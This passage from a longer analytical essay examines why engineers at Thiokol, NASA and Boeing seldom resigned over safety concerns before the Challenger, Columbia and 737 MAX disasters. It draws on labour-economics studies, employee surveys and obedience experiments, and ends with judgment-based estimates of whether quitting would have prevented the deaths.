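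Boeing was following the rest of American industry in moving away from traditional pensions. *Breaking the Implicit Contract* (Patki, 2019) reports that these plans covered 61 percent of private-sector workers with any pension in 1980 and 16 percent in 2015. If traditional pensions had been the main reason engineers did not resign, protest resignations should have become noticeably more common between the Challenger and 737 MAX disasters. Ewbank's resignation is the only clear candidate, and he left before either pension freeze.

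The pension explanation is stronger at NASA, where employees kept their pensions. Rodney Rocha's first assignment was Columbia, which was finished in 1979, so he had worked on the shuttle for more than two decades when he drafted his unsent e-mail in 2003. Kim and Wroblewski found that pensions matter at that stage of a career. Still, their result implies that only two or three in every hundred federal employees like him would have stayed under the older pension system but left under the less generous one.

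### Specialized skills and lost earnings

Gustman and Steinmeier's finding about pay leads to a more promising explanation. People rarely leave a job that pays much more than any other they could get. That gap may exist because the employer pays well, because the employee has spent years learning things that no other company needs, or both. Boisjoly's detailed knowledge of one booster joint was a firm-specific skill of this kind, unlike his general knowledge of seals and structures.

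Economists can't easily observe what somebody would earn elsewhere, so they study displaced workers, people who lost their jobs because an employer cut back or closed. In *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses*, Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury (2018) followed people who lost jobs in Washington State, where Boeing builds most of its airliners, during the recession that began in 2007. Five years later, these workers earned 16 percent less than comparable people who had kept their jobs. The old employer's generosity accounted for only 11 percent of the lost earnings. Lachowska and colleagues attributed most of the loss to skills that the next employer did not need, or to the loss of an unusually good match between worker and job.

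This is compatible with Gustman and Steinmeier's findings, even though they stressed high pay. They defined a premium as the gap between an employee's compensation and the best she could get elsewhere. Specialized skills can create such a gap even if her employer is no more generous than others.

Job cuts after the Cold War provide evidence of how aerospace and other defense workers fared when they had to find new work. Powers and Markusen (1999), in *A Just Transition?*, report that private defense employment fell from 3.5 million in 1987 to 2.1 million in 1996, and that the Los Angeles region lost 45 percent of its aerospace jobs between 1988 and 1994. They estimated that most displaced workers ended up in jobs that paid less and made little use of their skills, and that a sizable minority lost at least half their earnings. These proportions are rough because Powers and Markusen had no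 national sample and combined results from separate case studies.

Paul Ong and Janette Lawrence of UCLA studied aerospace workers who lost their jobs in California in 1989 and in 1991–92. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Aerospace Layoffs Lead to Chronic Joblessness*, 41 percent of the engineers were out of work for 27 weeks or more, almost the same share as among workers over 55. *Barriers to Rehiring of Displaced Workers* (Thomas and Ong, 2002) also found that California's aerospace engineers had long spells of unemployment, and lower pay once they found work.

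Congress had created special programs for aerospace workers on the assumption that their industry was unusual. *Life After Cutbacks*, from the policy research institute RAND, set out to test that assumption as part of a larger project on California's economy, which Dardia, McCarthy and colleagues (1996) summarized in *Defense Cutbacks*. Another analysis of California records, *Special government assistance to defense-dependent industry workers*, found that some aerospace workers suffered badly, but on the whole they fared about as well as people who had made other durable goods, such as cars or machinery.

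Two of the RAND researchers, Schoeni and Dardia, also measured losses among displaced workers in general, following 833,004 Californians in all industries from 1989 to 1994 in *Wage Losses of Displaced Workers in the 1990s*. A later version, *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers in the 1990s* (1997), put the long-run loss at 17 to 25 percent of earnings, with wide variation from person to person. If aerospace workers fared about as well as other manufacturing workers, a loss of around a fifth is a reasonable guess for them too. An engineer on $60,000 would immediately start losing about $12,000 a year, which for most people is a stronger deterrent than a smaller pension in 20 years.

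A displaced worker is an imperfect stand-in for someone who resigns on principle. Thousands of Californian engineers were looking for work at once, during a recession. Someone who plans to leave can wait until she has found a suitable job, so her loss should be smaller. Someone who denounces her employer as she leaves could do worse than a displaced worker, especially in an industry with few customers. Boisjoly, who had not resigned in protest, believed that NASA had blackballed him for testifying.

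Defense employment was also still growing when Boisjoly wrote his memo in July 1985, and Powers and Markusen date its peak to 1987. An experienced structural engineer probably had a better chance of finding aerospace work that summer than at any time in the next ten years. Texas A&M University's instructor's guide to the case, *The Space Shuttle Challenger Disaster*, tells students that a man of his age with a family had little prospect of a new job if Thiokol fired him, but it gives no evidence for this. Boisjoly was 47 and had changed employers only five years earlier. The guide's warning is more plausible for an engineer dismissed for disloyalty than for one who left quietly for a competitor.

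Specialized skills therefore explain more than pensions do, and nearly every engineer in the three cases had them. But people change careers, move for a spouse's job or retire early even when it means losing a fifth of their earnings. A loss of that size explains why engineers do not resign lightly, though it is less convincing as the main reason why those who feared a fatal accident stayed.

### One-employer towns and home ownership

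An engineer's skills may be worth a good deal to another company, but that doesn't help her much if the nearest one is 500 miles away. When one employer dominates a local market, it can pay less or treat people worse without losing many of them. Quinby and Wettstein interpreted their Rhode Island results this way. Teachers, who had few other places to teach, responded less than half as strongly to losing benefits as other state employees did. Even the other employees responded far less than economists would expect if many employers had been competing for them.

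Thiokol's part of Utah was a market of this kind. Box Elder County, which contains Brigham City and the plant, had about 33,000 residents at the 1980 census. The 2,500 people who worked on the shuttle program equaled one resident in 13, counting children and pensioners, and the plant had other rocket work too. Some employees commuted from neighboring counties, so the ratio is only a rough measure of how much the area relied on Thiokol. An engineer could have moved to Hercules, a rival maker of solid-fuel rockets with a plant outside Salt Lake City, but he would have faced a long commute or had to relocate.

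Long Beach, California, is a better-documented example. McDonnell Douglas built airliners and military transports there until Boeing bought the company in 1997. Economic Roundtable's *Economic Restructuring in Long Beach* reports that aerospace employed 36,100 people in the city in 1992, 22 percent of all workers there, and paid 30 percent of all wages. Almost all of them worked for McDonnell Douglas. According to the report, aerospace's share of employment was about five times as high as in Los Angeles County as a whole. Aerospace jobs paid about $43,000 a year, more than jobs in any other industry in the city except water transportation.

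Yet Long Beach was a one-employer town inside a region full of aerospace companies. The regional losses Powers and Markusen describe imply that greater Los Angeles had about 280,000 aerospace jobs in 1988. An engineer who fell out with McDonnell Douglas that year could have joined a competitor without moving. That advantage disappeared when the whole industry shrank. The Los Angeles Times' *Rosy jobs numbers blind us to the bleak reality* (2015) describes Martin Saldana, who lost his job at 51 as Boeing wound down Long Beach's last big production line. He did not panic at first, but his prospects soon worsened.

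Owning a house also discourages people from changing jobs. Gustman and Steinmeier estimated that homeowners were 23 percentage points less likely than otherwise similar men to change jobs over five years, many times the effect they found for backloading. Some of this gap must reflect who buys houses, since people who expect to move soon are more likely to rent. But a homeowner who moves does have to pay an agent and a mover, and may have to give up a cheap mortgage. In a one-employer town, the most likely buyers work for the company the homeowner is leaving, and if that company is in trouble, they may be selling their own houses at the same time.

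Location probably mattered more at Thiokol than in the other cases. Rocha worked in Houston, a large city with many engineering employers, although few of them needed an expert on the shuttle's structure. The Boeing engineers lived around Seattle, where an engineer could leave aerospace without moving. Boisjoly had moved from California to Utah for the Thiokol job, which suggests that he could have moved again, though not that he would have wanted to. Ebeling had more reason to stay because his daughter worked at the same plant.

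### The same losses as a reason for silence

An engineer fired for speaking up loses the same pension and fifth of her earnings as one who quits, so fear for her livelihood should discourage voice as well as exit.

The pension loss should deter resigning more than complaining, though, because someone who resigns is certain to lose the money, while someone who complains only risks losing it. If the engineer with 20 years' service sees a one-in-ten chance that she will lose her job for complaining, her expected pension loss is about $2,100 a year, compared with $21,400 if she resigns. Money can therefore explain why a person who has decided to act writes a memo instead of resigning.

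The comparison changes if an engineer expects retaliation, as Ewbank did in 2019. If she thinks she will probably lose her job for complaining, she has no financial reason to prefer complaining to quitting, and would do better to find other work quietly before doing either.

In a one-employer town like Brigham City, an engineer who tells the press that the boosters are unsafe may endanger the contract that pays his neighbors, while one who quietly leaves for California harms nobody there. The colleague who threatened to leave his children on the Boisjolys' doorstep was objecting to testimony rather than to a resignation. Dependence on one employer should therefore discourage engineers from going to the press even more than it discourages them from leaving. The Thiokol engineers who testified did so despite that pressure.

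If livelihood were decisive, the people with the least to lose would have spoken most openly. Some of the Boeing and FAA dissenters fit this pattern. Pierson did most of his escalating after he retired, and Joe Jacobsen wrote to a victim's parents within weeks of retiring. But McDonald had about 26 years of service and four children when he contradicted NASA at a closed hearing, and Bickeboeller complained for 13 years while employed at Boeing. Financial security seems to have made it easier to speak in public, but some people did so without it.

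### NASA's buyouts and the Voyager Declaration

In 2025 NASA's employees were paid to leave, the opposite of a pension penalty. The Trump administration, which wanted a smaller federal workforce, offered civil servants "deferred resignation", which let them stop working and draw their salaries for several more months before leaving. In July NASA said that about 3,870 people had applied in two rounds. Together with about 500 departures through ordinary turnover, the agency expected this to reduce its civil-service workforce from about 18,000 to about 14,000.

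On 21 July, a few days before the second round closed, a group of current and former employees published a protest called the Voyager Declaration, addressed to the acting administrator, Sean Duffy. It had nearly 300 signatures, more than half of them anonymous. The signers objected to budget cuts, canceled missions and the loss of experienced staff. They also opposed weakening NASA's system of technical authority, which lets engineers challenge a program on safety without going through its managers. NASA had strengthened that system after the Columbia disaster, and the declaration was dedicated to astronauts who had died in the agency's accidents.

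About one in five employees chose to leave, a far larger response than any in the pension studies. The offer of several months' pay doesn't fully explain this. The White House had proposed cutting NASA's budget by about a quarter, and employees had reason to think that layoffs would follow if too few people volunteered. Many of those who left were also old enough to retire, and some had probably planned to do so within a year or two.

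These figures don't show how many people left NASA over safety. Nobody had to give a reason for accepting the offer, so the total includes both engineers who feared another Columbia and accountants who wanted to move closer to family. The declaration combined a safety complaint with objections to lost science and lost jobs, and a person could sign it for any of these reasons. Some signers had already left the agency, and others may have signed in July and taken the money a week later. The anonymous signatures are easier to interpret, because people who withheld their names had decided to speak but evidently still thought it could harm them.

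## Surveys and experiments on who speaks up, who leaves and who stays silent

Labour-market records show when people leave a job, but not whether they complained first or kept a worry to themselves for years. To find out, psychologists and management researchers have surveyed employees about how they respond to problems at work, and have run experiments in which volunteers must obey, refuse or report. Few of their subjects were engineers, and none had to decide about a launch, but the researchers could count the people who stayed silent, whom accident inquiries mostly miss.

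### Tests of exit and voice among employees

Rusbult, Farrell and colleagues (1988), in *Impact of Exchange Variables on Exit, Voice, Loyalty, and Neglect*, added a fourth response, neglect, to Hirschman's exit, voice and loyalty. An employee who neglects her work stops trying, for example by coming in late, making careless mistakes or running personal errands on company time. They also redefined loyalty, which Hirschman had treated as an attachment, as the behavior of waiting patiently for conditions to improve. Loyalty in this sense and neglect are both kinds of silence, because the employee doesn't voice her objection. The difference between them still matters in a dangerous industry, because an engineer who is waiting patiently keeps checking her calculations.

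Rusbult and colleagues expected the choice to depend on how satisfied an employee had been before the trouble started, how good her alternatives were and how much she had invested in the job. Their measure of investment covered retirement money, job-specific training, friends at work and ties to the community. It therefore combined pensions, specialized skills and one-employer towns, three of the five explanations for why engineers stay.

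In the spring of 1983, researchers sent questionnaires to 864 union members at a large communications company, and 473 replied. The table gives standardized coefficients, which show how many standard deviations each response changes when one influence rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same. Figures in parentheses were too small to distinguish from zero.

| Influence | Exit | Voice | Patient waiting | Neglect |
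|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | −0.43 | (−0.07) | 0.33 | −0.11 |
| Investment in the job | −0.12 | 0.16 | (0.05) | −0.12 |
| Quality of alternatives | 0.23 | 0.28 | (−0.04) | (−0.05) |
| Share of variation explained | 34% | 8% | 12% | 2.5% |

Leaving was much easier to predict than speaking up. Together, the three influences accounted for about a third of the variation in exit, which here meant thinking about quitting or looking for other work, but only 8 percent of the variation in voice. Employees with more invested in the job were slightly less inclined to leave and slightly more inclined to speak up. The evidence on pensions and skills was also better at explaining why people stay than why some of them speak up.

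Employees with good job prospects elsewhere were more inclined both to leave and to speak up, perhaps because someone who could find another job risks less by annoying her boss. This counts against Hirschman's view that easy exit weakens voice, and fits Clark, Golder and Golder's argument that voice depends on the ability to leave. Hirschman could still be right about the organization as a whole, because the 1983 survey covered only current employees and would have missed the company's sharpest critics if they had already left.

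Overall, employees who complained more also thought somewhat more about quitting, with a correlation of 0.21 between voice and exit. A long record of memos is therefore not evidence that an engineer has decided to stay.

Rusbult and colleagues also ran two experiments with students. In one, 128 students imagined being an employee whose bosses gave conflicting instructions. An attractive job offer raised the average score for exit from 2.44 to 5.65 on a nine-point scale, but raised voice only from 6.21 to 6.75. In the other, 80 students spent two hours in a mock newsroom, where the work became harder and a supervisor's comments ruder ("Are you awake!"). At the end, each chose one of four memos to send him. Twenty-four asked to transfer to another task, 23 asked to discuss changes, 20 said they had lost enthusiasm and 13 were content to carry on. When the other task paid well, 16 students asked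 to transfer and 11 asked for changes, compared with 8 and 12 when it did not. Good alternatives made students in the first experiment say they were more willing to speak up, but in the second, where students had to choose one response, they mainly increased requests to transfer.

Rusbult and Lowery, in *When Bureaucrats Get the Blues*, applied the same scheme to a 1979 survey of federal employees, a group that includes NASA's engineers. Satisfaction and investment were again associated with more voice and less exit.

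All these results concern ordinary grievances. The voice scale in the 1983 survey ranged from pressing a good idea on the company to being willing to "blow the whistle" if things were seriously wrong, and a high score could come entirely from the milder items. The respondents also belonged to a union, which makes complaining safer. *Voice Flows to and around Leaders* (Detert, Burris and colleagues, 2013) divided voice more finely, by whether the listener was a peer or a superior, and inside or outside the speaker's unit. An engineer's memo to her manager differs from her call to a regulator in the same way.

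McClean, Burris and Detert (2013), in *When Does Voice Lead to Exit?*, followed 136 restaurants over two periods and compared how much the staff spoke up with how many later left. Whether more voice went with more or fewer departures depended on three characteristics of the managers that signaled whether they were able and willing to change things. This matches Curtis Ewbank's first departure from Boeing, which followed repeated refusals of the same proposal. It also qualifies the usual summary of the research, given in *Voice More and Stay Longer*, that employees who are free to air their concerns are less likely to quit, because employees can be free to speak and still get nowhere.

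Waiters change jobs often and lose little by it, so a disappointed waiter can quit within weeks. An equally disappointed aerospace engineer, who has more to lose by leaving, may stay but stop speaking up. Burris, Detert and Chiaburu (2008), in *Quitting before leaving*, studied this kind of withdrawal, in which employees mentally detach from the organization but stay on the payroll and would appear loyal in personnel files.

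### What engineering codes ask of an overruled engineer

Professional identity, which Rusbult and colleagues did not measure, may explain some of the voice that their three influences could not. An engineer learns early that she has duties to people other than her employer, and codes of ethics set out those duties. The National Society of Professional Engineers, a US association, tells its members to put the safety, health and welfare of the public first. If someone overrules an engineer's judgment in circumstances that endanger life or property, she must notify her employer or client and any other appropriate authority. If her employer insists on plans that fall short of engineering standards, she must refuse to complete or sign them, notify the proper authorities and withdraw from the project.

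The code requires voice, escalation and sometimes a partial exit, but it does not tell an engineer to resign from the company. An engineer who followed it exactly would object, go over her manager's head, refuse to sign and stay in her job. Allan McDonald did most of this on the night before the Challenger launch. If engineers take their idea of duty from such codes, it is not very surprising that few resign in protest.

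The code sets a stricter standard for escalation than most of the known dissenters did. Roger Boisjoly and Rodney Rocha thought managers were entitled to make the final decision. The code is compatible with that view because it doesn't give the decision to the engineer, but it requires her to notify another authority when the decision endangers lives. After Thiokol reversed its advice, McDonald kept arguing with NASA's managers in Florida, but none of the engineers on the call in Utah told NASA that they still objected. In their defense, NASA had already heard their objections, and the code lets the engineer judge which other authority is "appropriate".

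The code also has little force in aerospace. Most American states let manufacturers employ engineers without a professional license, so an engineer at Thiokol or Boeing who ignored the code would rarely have had a license to lose. The code could influence her only through her own sense of what a good engineer does.

Professional duty may also conflict with loyalty to the firm. In psychological experiments, people who value fairness above loyalty are more willing to report wrongdoing to a third party, whereas Hirschman expected loyalty to encourage voice. Both can be right if loyalty encourages people to complain inside the organization but discourages them from going outside it. A professional code that ranks the public above the employer would then matter most after internal complaints have failed.

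### Fear among Boeing's certification staff

The FAA relied on Boeing's authorized representatives to withhold approval from designs that did not comply, so dissent was part of their job. In the company's November 2016 survey, 39 percent of them said they had experienced undue pressure. Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, stressed instead in his testimony to the House Transportation Committee that 97 percent understood how to report such pressure. More than 80 percent were also confident that procedures existed to deal with it, according to a Wall Street Journal article reposted online as *From WSJ*. But 29 percent worried about the consequences of using those procedures.

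Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, give three reasons why employees do not take concerns to regulators: many have never heard of the reporting program, doubt that the regulator will investigate, or fear retaliation. Not knowing about the program was probably not much of an obstacle at Boeing.

Fear can explain only part of any silence there. Even if everybody who feared the consequences had also experienced pressure, roughly one respondent in ten had experienced pressure and was not afraid to report it. Some of these people may have been unsure that they had anything to report. Respondents named the "dual role" of authorized representatives as a source of confusion, and according to the survey material, conflict can arise when employees have to approve technical proposals they developed. An engineer in that position would have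 to object to her own work. The survey is weak evidence about the 737 MAX in particular, since it covered people working on a range of airliners, as reported in Bloomberg's *Congress Eyes Internal Employee Survey in Boeing Max Probe*.

Boeing repeated the survey, and the later figures come from Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing’s Delegated Workforce* (2022) and Boeing's *2025 Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2025). The wording changed from "undue pressure" to "interference".

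| Year | Who ran the survey | Perceived pressure or interference | Feared consequences of reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Boeing | 39% | 29% |
| 2019 | Boeing | 40.1% | 37.1% |
| 2022 | Outside firm | 13.9% | 24.1% |
| 2023 | Outside firm | 12.1% | No figure |
| 2024 | Outside firm | 8.9% | No figure |

Between 2019 and 2022, perceived interference fell by about two-thirds, but fear of retaliation fell by only about a third. By 2022, more people feared retaliation than had recently encountered anything to report. Fear may persist after its cause is gone, because an employee who once saw a colleague punished has little reason to test whether the company has changed.

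The size of the improvement is uncertain. The 2022 survey was the first run by an outside firm, Integrity Lab, which developed the questions with the FAA, so Aviation Week cautions against comparing its results closely with earlier ones. About 40 percent of staff did not respond in 2019, and 29 percent did not in 2022. Frightened employees have good reason to ignore a survey commissioned by their employer, especially when the employer can compare answers by location and job function, so the true level of fear could be higher than the published one.

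Other inquiries found less improvement. The FAA ran its own survey in the summer of 2021, in which 35 percent of the Boeing employees raised conflicts of interest and a lack of independence, according to Levin's *Boeing employees’ safety independence is under scrutiny by FAA*. In 2024, an FAA expert panel conducting a review that drew on more than 250 interviews heard certification staff question whether Boeing's reporting systems would protect them from retaliation. That May, Boeing surveyed a different group, about 2,100 manufacturing staff. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *New Details of Boeing’s Safety Failures and Pressure to Prioritize Profits* (2024) reports that only 47 percent responded favorably to the statement that schedule pressure did not make their team lower its standards.

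Submissions to Speak Up, Boeing's confidential reporting channel, rose by 220 percent from 2023 to 2024. The chief project engineer for the 737 took this to mean that people felt more comfortable raising issues. They may also have had more concerns, because a panel had blown out of a 737 in flight in January 2024. FLYING's *Boeing Attempts to Shift Culture After Employee Survey Shows Morale Issues* (2025) reports that 67 percent of survey respondents said they were proud to work at Boeing, down from 91 percent in 2013. If pride is a fair measure of loyalty, voice increased while loyalty fell, which Hirschman would not have predicted. But a reporting channel that became easier to use and an accident that gave everyone a reason to use it could easily have outweighed any effect of loyalty.

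### Obeying when refusal costs almost nothing

In surveys, employees may attribute their silence to fear of retaliation because it is a more respectable reason than embarrassment or deference. One way to separate these motives is to remove the threat of retaliation and see whether people speak up.

*On the dynamics of disobedience* (Bocchiaro and Zimbardo, 2017) describes an experiment in which a researcher asked each of 149 Dutch university students to write an enthusiastic message recruiting volunteers for a plainly unethical study of sensory deprivation. He said that participants in his last study had suffered anxiety, depression and hallucinations, that he had refused to release some who asked to leave, and that the new study would be longer. He admitted that his career mattered more to him than anybody's safety, then left the student alone to think. Bocchiaro and Zimbardo later repeated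 the experiment in Italy, where the message had to use a word such as "exciting" or "superb" and could not mention the dangers.

The Dutch students could write the message, refuse, or report the researcher to the university's ethics committee by ticking a box on a form and putting it in a mailbox. About 77 percent complied, 14 percent refused and 9 percent reported him. When the researchers described the situation to 138 other students and asked what they would do, only 4 percent thought they would comply.

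Most of the students did as the stranger asked, although they would probably never meet him again and had no pension, house or career at stake. A social setting can evidently keep people silent even when speaking up carries no material penalty. The engineers who objected before the Challenger and Columbia disasters had far more to lose, so their persistence is more remarkable and their colleagues' silence is easier to understand.

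Refusing was also more common than reporting, by about three to two. Much like an engineer who quietly quits, a student who refused without reporting avoided taking part herself but left the researcher free to ask the next person. The researchers could count such students because they observed everyone, whereas accident inquiries mostly miss the engineers who leave quietly.

In the Italian version, Bocchiaro and Zimbardo used 600 students in six groups of 100 and recorded only whether each student refused. Before making the request, they paid the students and told them they could keep the money if they withdrew.

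| Situation | Share refusing |
|---|---|
| Standard request | 21% |
| Told that the previous student had refused | 26% |
| Had just refused another unethical request | 42% |
| Would also have to attend a series of long meetings | 59% |
| Sat beside two students who refused aloud | 76% |
| Only imagined the situation | 86% |

Among the students who faced the real request, having two dissenting companions had by far the largest effect. The odds of refusal were more than 12 times as high as in the standard situation, after adjusting for how readily students deferred to authority. Deference mattered much less, with the odds of refusal about a third lower for students who scored one standard deviation higher on a scale of authoritarian attitudes. This suggests that asking who else was present is more useful than looking for a type of engineer who dissents.

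At Thiokol, however, two engineers argued aloud during the private break, and their colleagues did not join in. The difference may be that the managers asked nothing of those colleagues. In the experiment, a student beside two rebels still had to write the message or refuse. An engineer who disapproved of the launch could do nothing, because the decision would go ahead without him. The laboratory result applies more directly to people whose signature or labor the organization needs.

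Hearing that an absent student had refused made almost no difference, and the gap between 21 and 26 percent could easily be chance. This bears on protest resignations because an engineer who resigns is no longer in the room, and her colleagues can only hear about her dissent. If the result carries over, she would embolden them more by objecting beside them than by leaving. It may not carry over fully, because the absent student was an anonymous stranger, while colleagues would find a respected engineer's absence hard to overlook.

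Some of the students who refused had no moral objection. One thought the deprivation research was valuable but refused because they did not want to attend the meetings. Similarly, some departures that seem principled may have owed as much to long hours or a tedious assignment as to principle.

The experiment is a limited guide to how engineers act when lives are at stake. The students had minutes to decide and no special knowledge, and the people at risk would suffer rather than die. Compliance also varies with the set-up. In *Defying unjust authority* (Bocchiaro and Zimbardo, 2010), students were told to make increasingly hostile comments to another participant, and only 30 percent obeyed throughout. The victim's presence may have made it easier to stop. Engineers rarely work beside the passengers, though astronauts did visit the plants that built their rockets.

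The most widely applicable result may be the gap between predicted and actual behavior. In Italy, 86 percent of the students who only imagined the situation said they would refuse, while 21 percent of those who faced it refused. This casts doubt on any survey that asks people how they would respond, including the imagined office dispute in which Rusbult and colleagues found high scores for voice. It also makes it unwise to judge a silent engineer by imagining what one would have done.

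The conditions for speaking up look rather similar among employees who have seen real wrongdoing. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, summarizes research by Marcia Miceli, Janet Near and two colleagues on what precedes a report, including having sufficient evidence, having co-workers who don't dismiss the concern, and feeling some leverage. Rocha lacked all three during Columbia's flight, since he had no photograph of the wing, his colleagues were doubtful and his managers were unresponsive.

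### Whether a softer landing brings out complaints

If fear of dismissal keeps people quiet, they should complain more when losing a job costs them less. Unemployment insurance offers a way to test this. In the United States, it pays part of the former wage to people who lose their jobs, but generally not to those who quit by choice. A more generous benefit helps an engineer who is fired for complaining but not one who resigns in protest, so it should encourage voice without encouraging exit.

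Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) found that after large increases in these benefits, employees filed more workplace safety complaints with the regulator. Violations and penalties also rose, so at least some of the additional complaints had merit. The increase was concentrated in firms where retaliation was more likely, such as those with poor employee relations.

This is a quasi-experiment, in which something outside the employees' control changed their situation, much as random assignment would. Employees did not choose the higher benefit, so differences in bravery cannot explain the result. A benefit increase might still coincide with something else, such as a slump that makes employers cut corners. But a slump alone would not readily explain why the effect was strongest where employees had most reason to expect retaliation.

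Of all this evidence, the insurance study comes closest to showing that fear of losing a job causes silence, and it measures actual complaints rather than intentions. Its findings are less certain to apply to aerospace engineers. A factory worker who reports a missing machine guard protects herself and the people next to her, while an engineer who reports a weak joint mostly protects strangers. States also cap the weekly payment, so it replaces a smaller share of an engineer's salary than of a factory worker's wages. Nor can insurance restore an engineer's reputation in an industry where a few customers decide who gets work.

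Rewards have a similar effect to insurance. The False Claims Act lets private citizens sue companies that defraud the federal government and keep part of what the government recovers. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, found that people filed more of these suits after appeals-court decisions made them more lucrative. The government also investigated for longer and joined a larger share of the suits, which suggests that the larger rewards led people to report useful information.

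Legal protection seems to work less reliably than money. Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2022) found that laws against retaliatory firing made workplaces safer only if employers faced strong enough penalties for breaking them. Congress gave employees of aircraft manufacturers such protection in 2020, and this finding suggests that its value to a Boeing engineer depends on the penalties Boeing would face for retaliating. Almost a quarter of the certification staff who answered the 2022 survey still feared retaliation.

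The insurance study seems to contradict the 1983 survey. Employees in the survey spoke up slightly more when they had more to lose by leaving, but employees with better insurance spoke up more because they had less to lose. The two groups were probably using different kinds of voice. Someone with a pension, a house and friends at the plant has good reason to want it well run, and she risks little by suggesting improvements to her manager but may risk all of it by complaining to a regulator. Such ties would then encourage employees to speak up inside the company and discourage them from going outside it. Rocha, who had worked on the shuttle for more than two decades, kept asking within NASA and went no further. Martin Bickeboeller had been at Boeing for about 27 years when he took his complaint to the FAA, so the tendency, if it is real, has exceptions.

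## Whether quitting would have changed the outcome

An engineer who stayed out of fear or habit may still have done the right thing if leaving would have achieved nothing. A resignation prevents a disaster only if it makes someone with the necessary power change a decision in time. To judge each moment when an engineer could have quit, we therefore need to know who had to change a decision, by when, and whether the resignation would have given that person new information or made it harder for them to go ahead.

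### What a resignation adds and takes away

A vice president who has already read an engineer's memo learns little from the engineer's resignation except how strongly she feels. A regulator who has never heard of the disputed part may learn a great deal, but only if she resigns in protest, since a quiet exit leaves out the reason. When several engineers resign together, the employer has more trouble replacing them and cannot easily dismiss the objection as one person's grudge. A threat to quit can work without anybody leaving, but only if the managers believe it.

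Quitting can also harm the people an engineer wants to protect, because her replacement may be more compliant. On the night before the Challenger launch, only Roger Boisjoly and Arnie Thompson kept arguing vigorously against launching during Thiokol's private break. If Boisjoly had quit the previous autumn, Thompson might have argued alone. An engineer who quits also loses access to new test results and can't testify about meetings held after she left. Quitting does good on balance only if it is more likely to change the decision than everything she would have done by staying.

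The grades below are estimates based on judgment. "Likely" means the act would have had more than a 50% chance of preventing the deaths, "possible" means a 10% to 50% chance, and "unlikely" means less than 10%.

### Thiokol in the second half of 1985

When Boisjoly wrote his memo in July 1985, Thiokol could put more people to work on the joint, but only NASA could stop the flights or forbid launches in cold weather. The launch was six months away, which left far too little time for a repair. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board noted that NASA took 32 months after the accident to redesign and requalify the booster. A rule against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit would have needed no new hardware and would have postponed the 28 January launch.

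Resigning was unlikely to help and might have made matters worse. NASA's booster managers already knew that hot gas was getting past the O-rings, so they would have learned little from a resignation. Their superiors knew less, and the presidential commission concluded that the people who made the launch decision would very probably have decided against launching if they had known all the facts. But a quiet resignation in August could not have informed them, and the repair team would have lost one of the engineers who best understood the effect of cold.

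A protest resignation could have reached NASA's leaders. If a newspaper had printed a memo warning that the booster joint could kill a crew, they would have had to ask about it. But Boisjoly testified that he had been comfortable with flights in normal conditions, so he could not honestly have said that the next shuttle was doomed. NASA could have replied that every crew had come home and that a team was already working on the problem. The resignation might have led NASA to set a temperature limit for launches, or only to reassure the public at a press conference.

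If all five engineers on the team had resigned together, the repair work would have stopped just as NASA was preparing to send an engineer to help with it. That makes a different outcome more likely, but still little more than possible.

A threat to quit was unlikely to save Challenger's crew unless the engineers had demanded a temperature limit instead of the extra staff and faster tests they were asking for. Thiokol might have given in to a threat, because it could not easily have replaced people who knew the joint, and Boisjoly later wrote that its managers let nothing interfere with producing and shipping boosters. But even if Thiokol had agreed to the engineers' requests at once, Challenger would still have flown with the old joint in January.

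### The night before the Challenger launch

Thiokol's managers had already heard every argument. The only new thing an engineer could have told NASA was that he still objected after the company reversed its recommendation. He had only the rest of the call, or at most the rest of the night, to do so.

If Boisjoly had silently walked out of the room, no one at NASA would have noticed. If he had said on the open line that he would resign rather than support the launch, he would have answered Stanley Reinartz's question about whether anyone disagreed. Saying "I still disagree" would also have answered it, but an offer to resign would have been harder to pass over, since everyone on the call could imagine how it would sound at an inquiry. Such an offer, or a threat to resign, might have been enough to stop the launch.

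A joint resignation had the best chance of delaying the launch. NASA wanted Thiokol's recommendation in writing, which suggests that NASA's managers did not want to launch without the contractor's consent. They would probably have waited a day if they had heard the company's seal experts resign one after another. This is the only point before the Challenger launch when quitting would likely have worked. But a joint resignation was also among the least realistic options, because men who had fallen silent during the break would have had to give up their jobs a few minutes later.

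### Columbia's sixteen days

Rodney Rocha needed Linda Ham, or someone above her, to restore the request for pictures of the wing. If he had resigned in protest during the flight, it would have been major news, with seven people in orbit and an engineer telling reporters that NASA had refused to look at the damage. NASA could have ended the story with little effort by taking the pictures.

The pictures alone would not have brought the crew home, however. NASA had no tested way to repair the wing in orbit. In September 2003, according to a press digest by Cowing (2003), the agency said it still could not fully meet the accident board's recommendation on in-flight repairs. The board did judge that another shuttle, Atlantis, could conceivably have rescued the crew if managers had established the damage early in the flight.

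Each step had to succeed for the crew to survive. Suppose, for illustration, that a protest resignation had a 60 percent chance of getting the pictures, the pictures had a 70 percent chance of showing the hole in time, and NASA then had a 40 percent chance of saving the crew. Multiplying these gives the crew about a 17 percent chance of survival. If the whole damage-assessment team had resigned and raised the first chance to 90 percent, the crew's chance would still be only about 25 percent. Survival is "possible" in both cases, and the rescue is the least likely step.

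A private threat to resign would probably have achieved nothing, since Rocha's managers already discounted his warnings and considered the matter closed. Quitting quietly would have made things worse, because the team would have lost its co-chair while the crew depended on its analysis. The e-mail he drafted but never sent contained most of the information a resignation would have conveyed, though without the publicity.

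### The 737 MAX's design years

Boeing had plenty of time to change the 737 MAX. The FAA approved the airplane in March 2017, after years of design work, and the first crash came 19 months later. The people who could have forced a change were Boeing's program leaders and the FAA's certification engineers, but many of the FAA engineers did not know what they were approving.

Jacobsen testified to the Senate that the FAA writes an "issue paper" when a manufacturer proposes something new, and that he would have been responsible for the technical content of one on MCAS, but there was none. Boeing had a reason to keep quiet. According to minutes of a June 2013 company meeting, there might be "a greater certification and training impact" if Boeing emphasized that MCAS was new. Jacobsen believed that at least half a dozen experienced FAA engineers in Seattle would have rejected the original design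 immediately if they had known about it.

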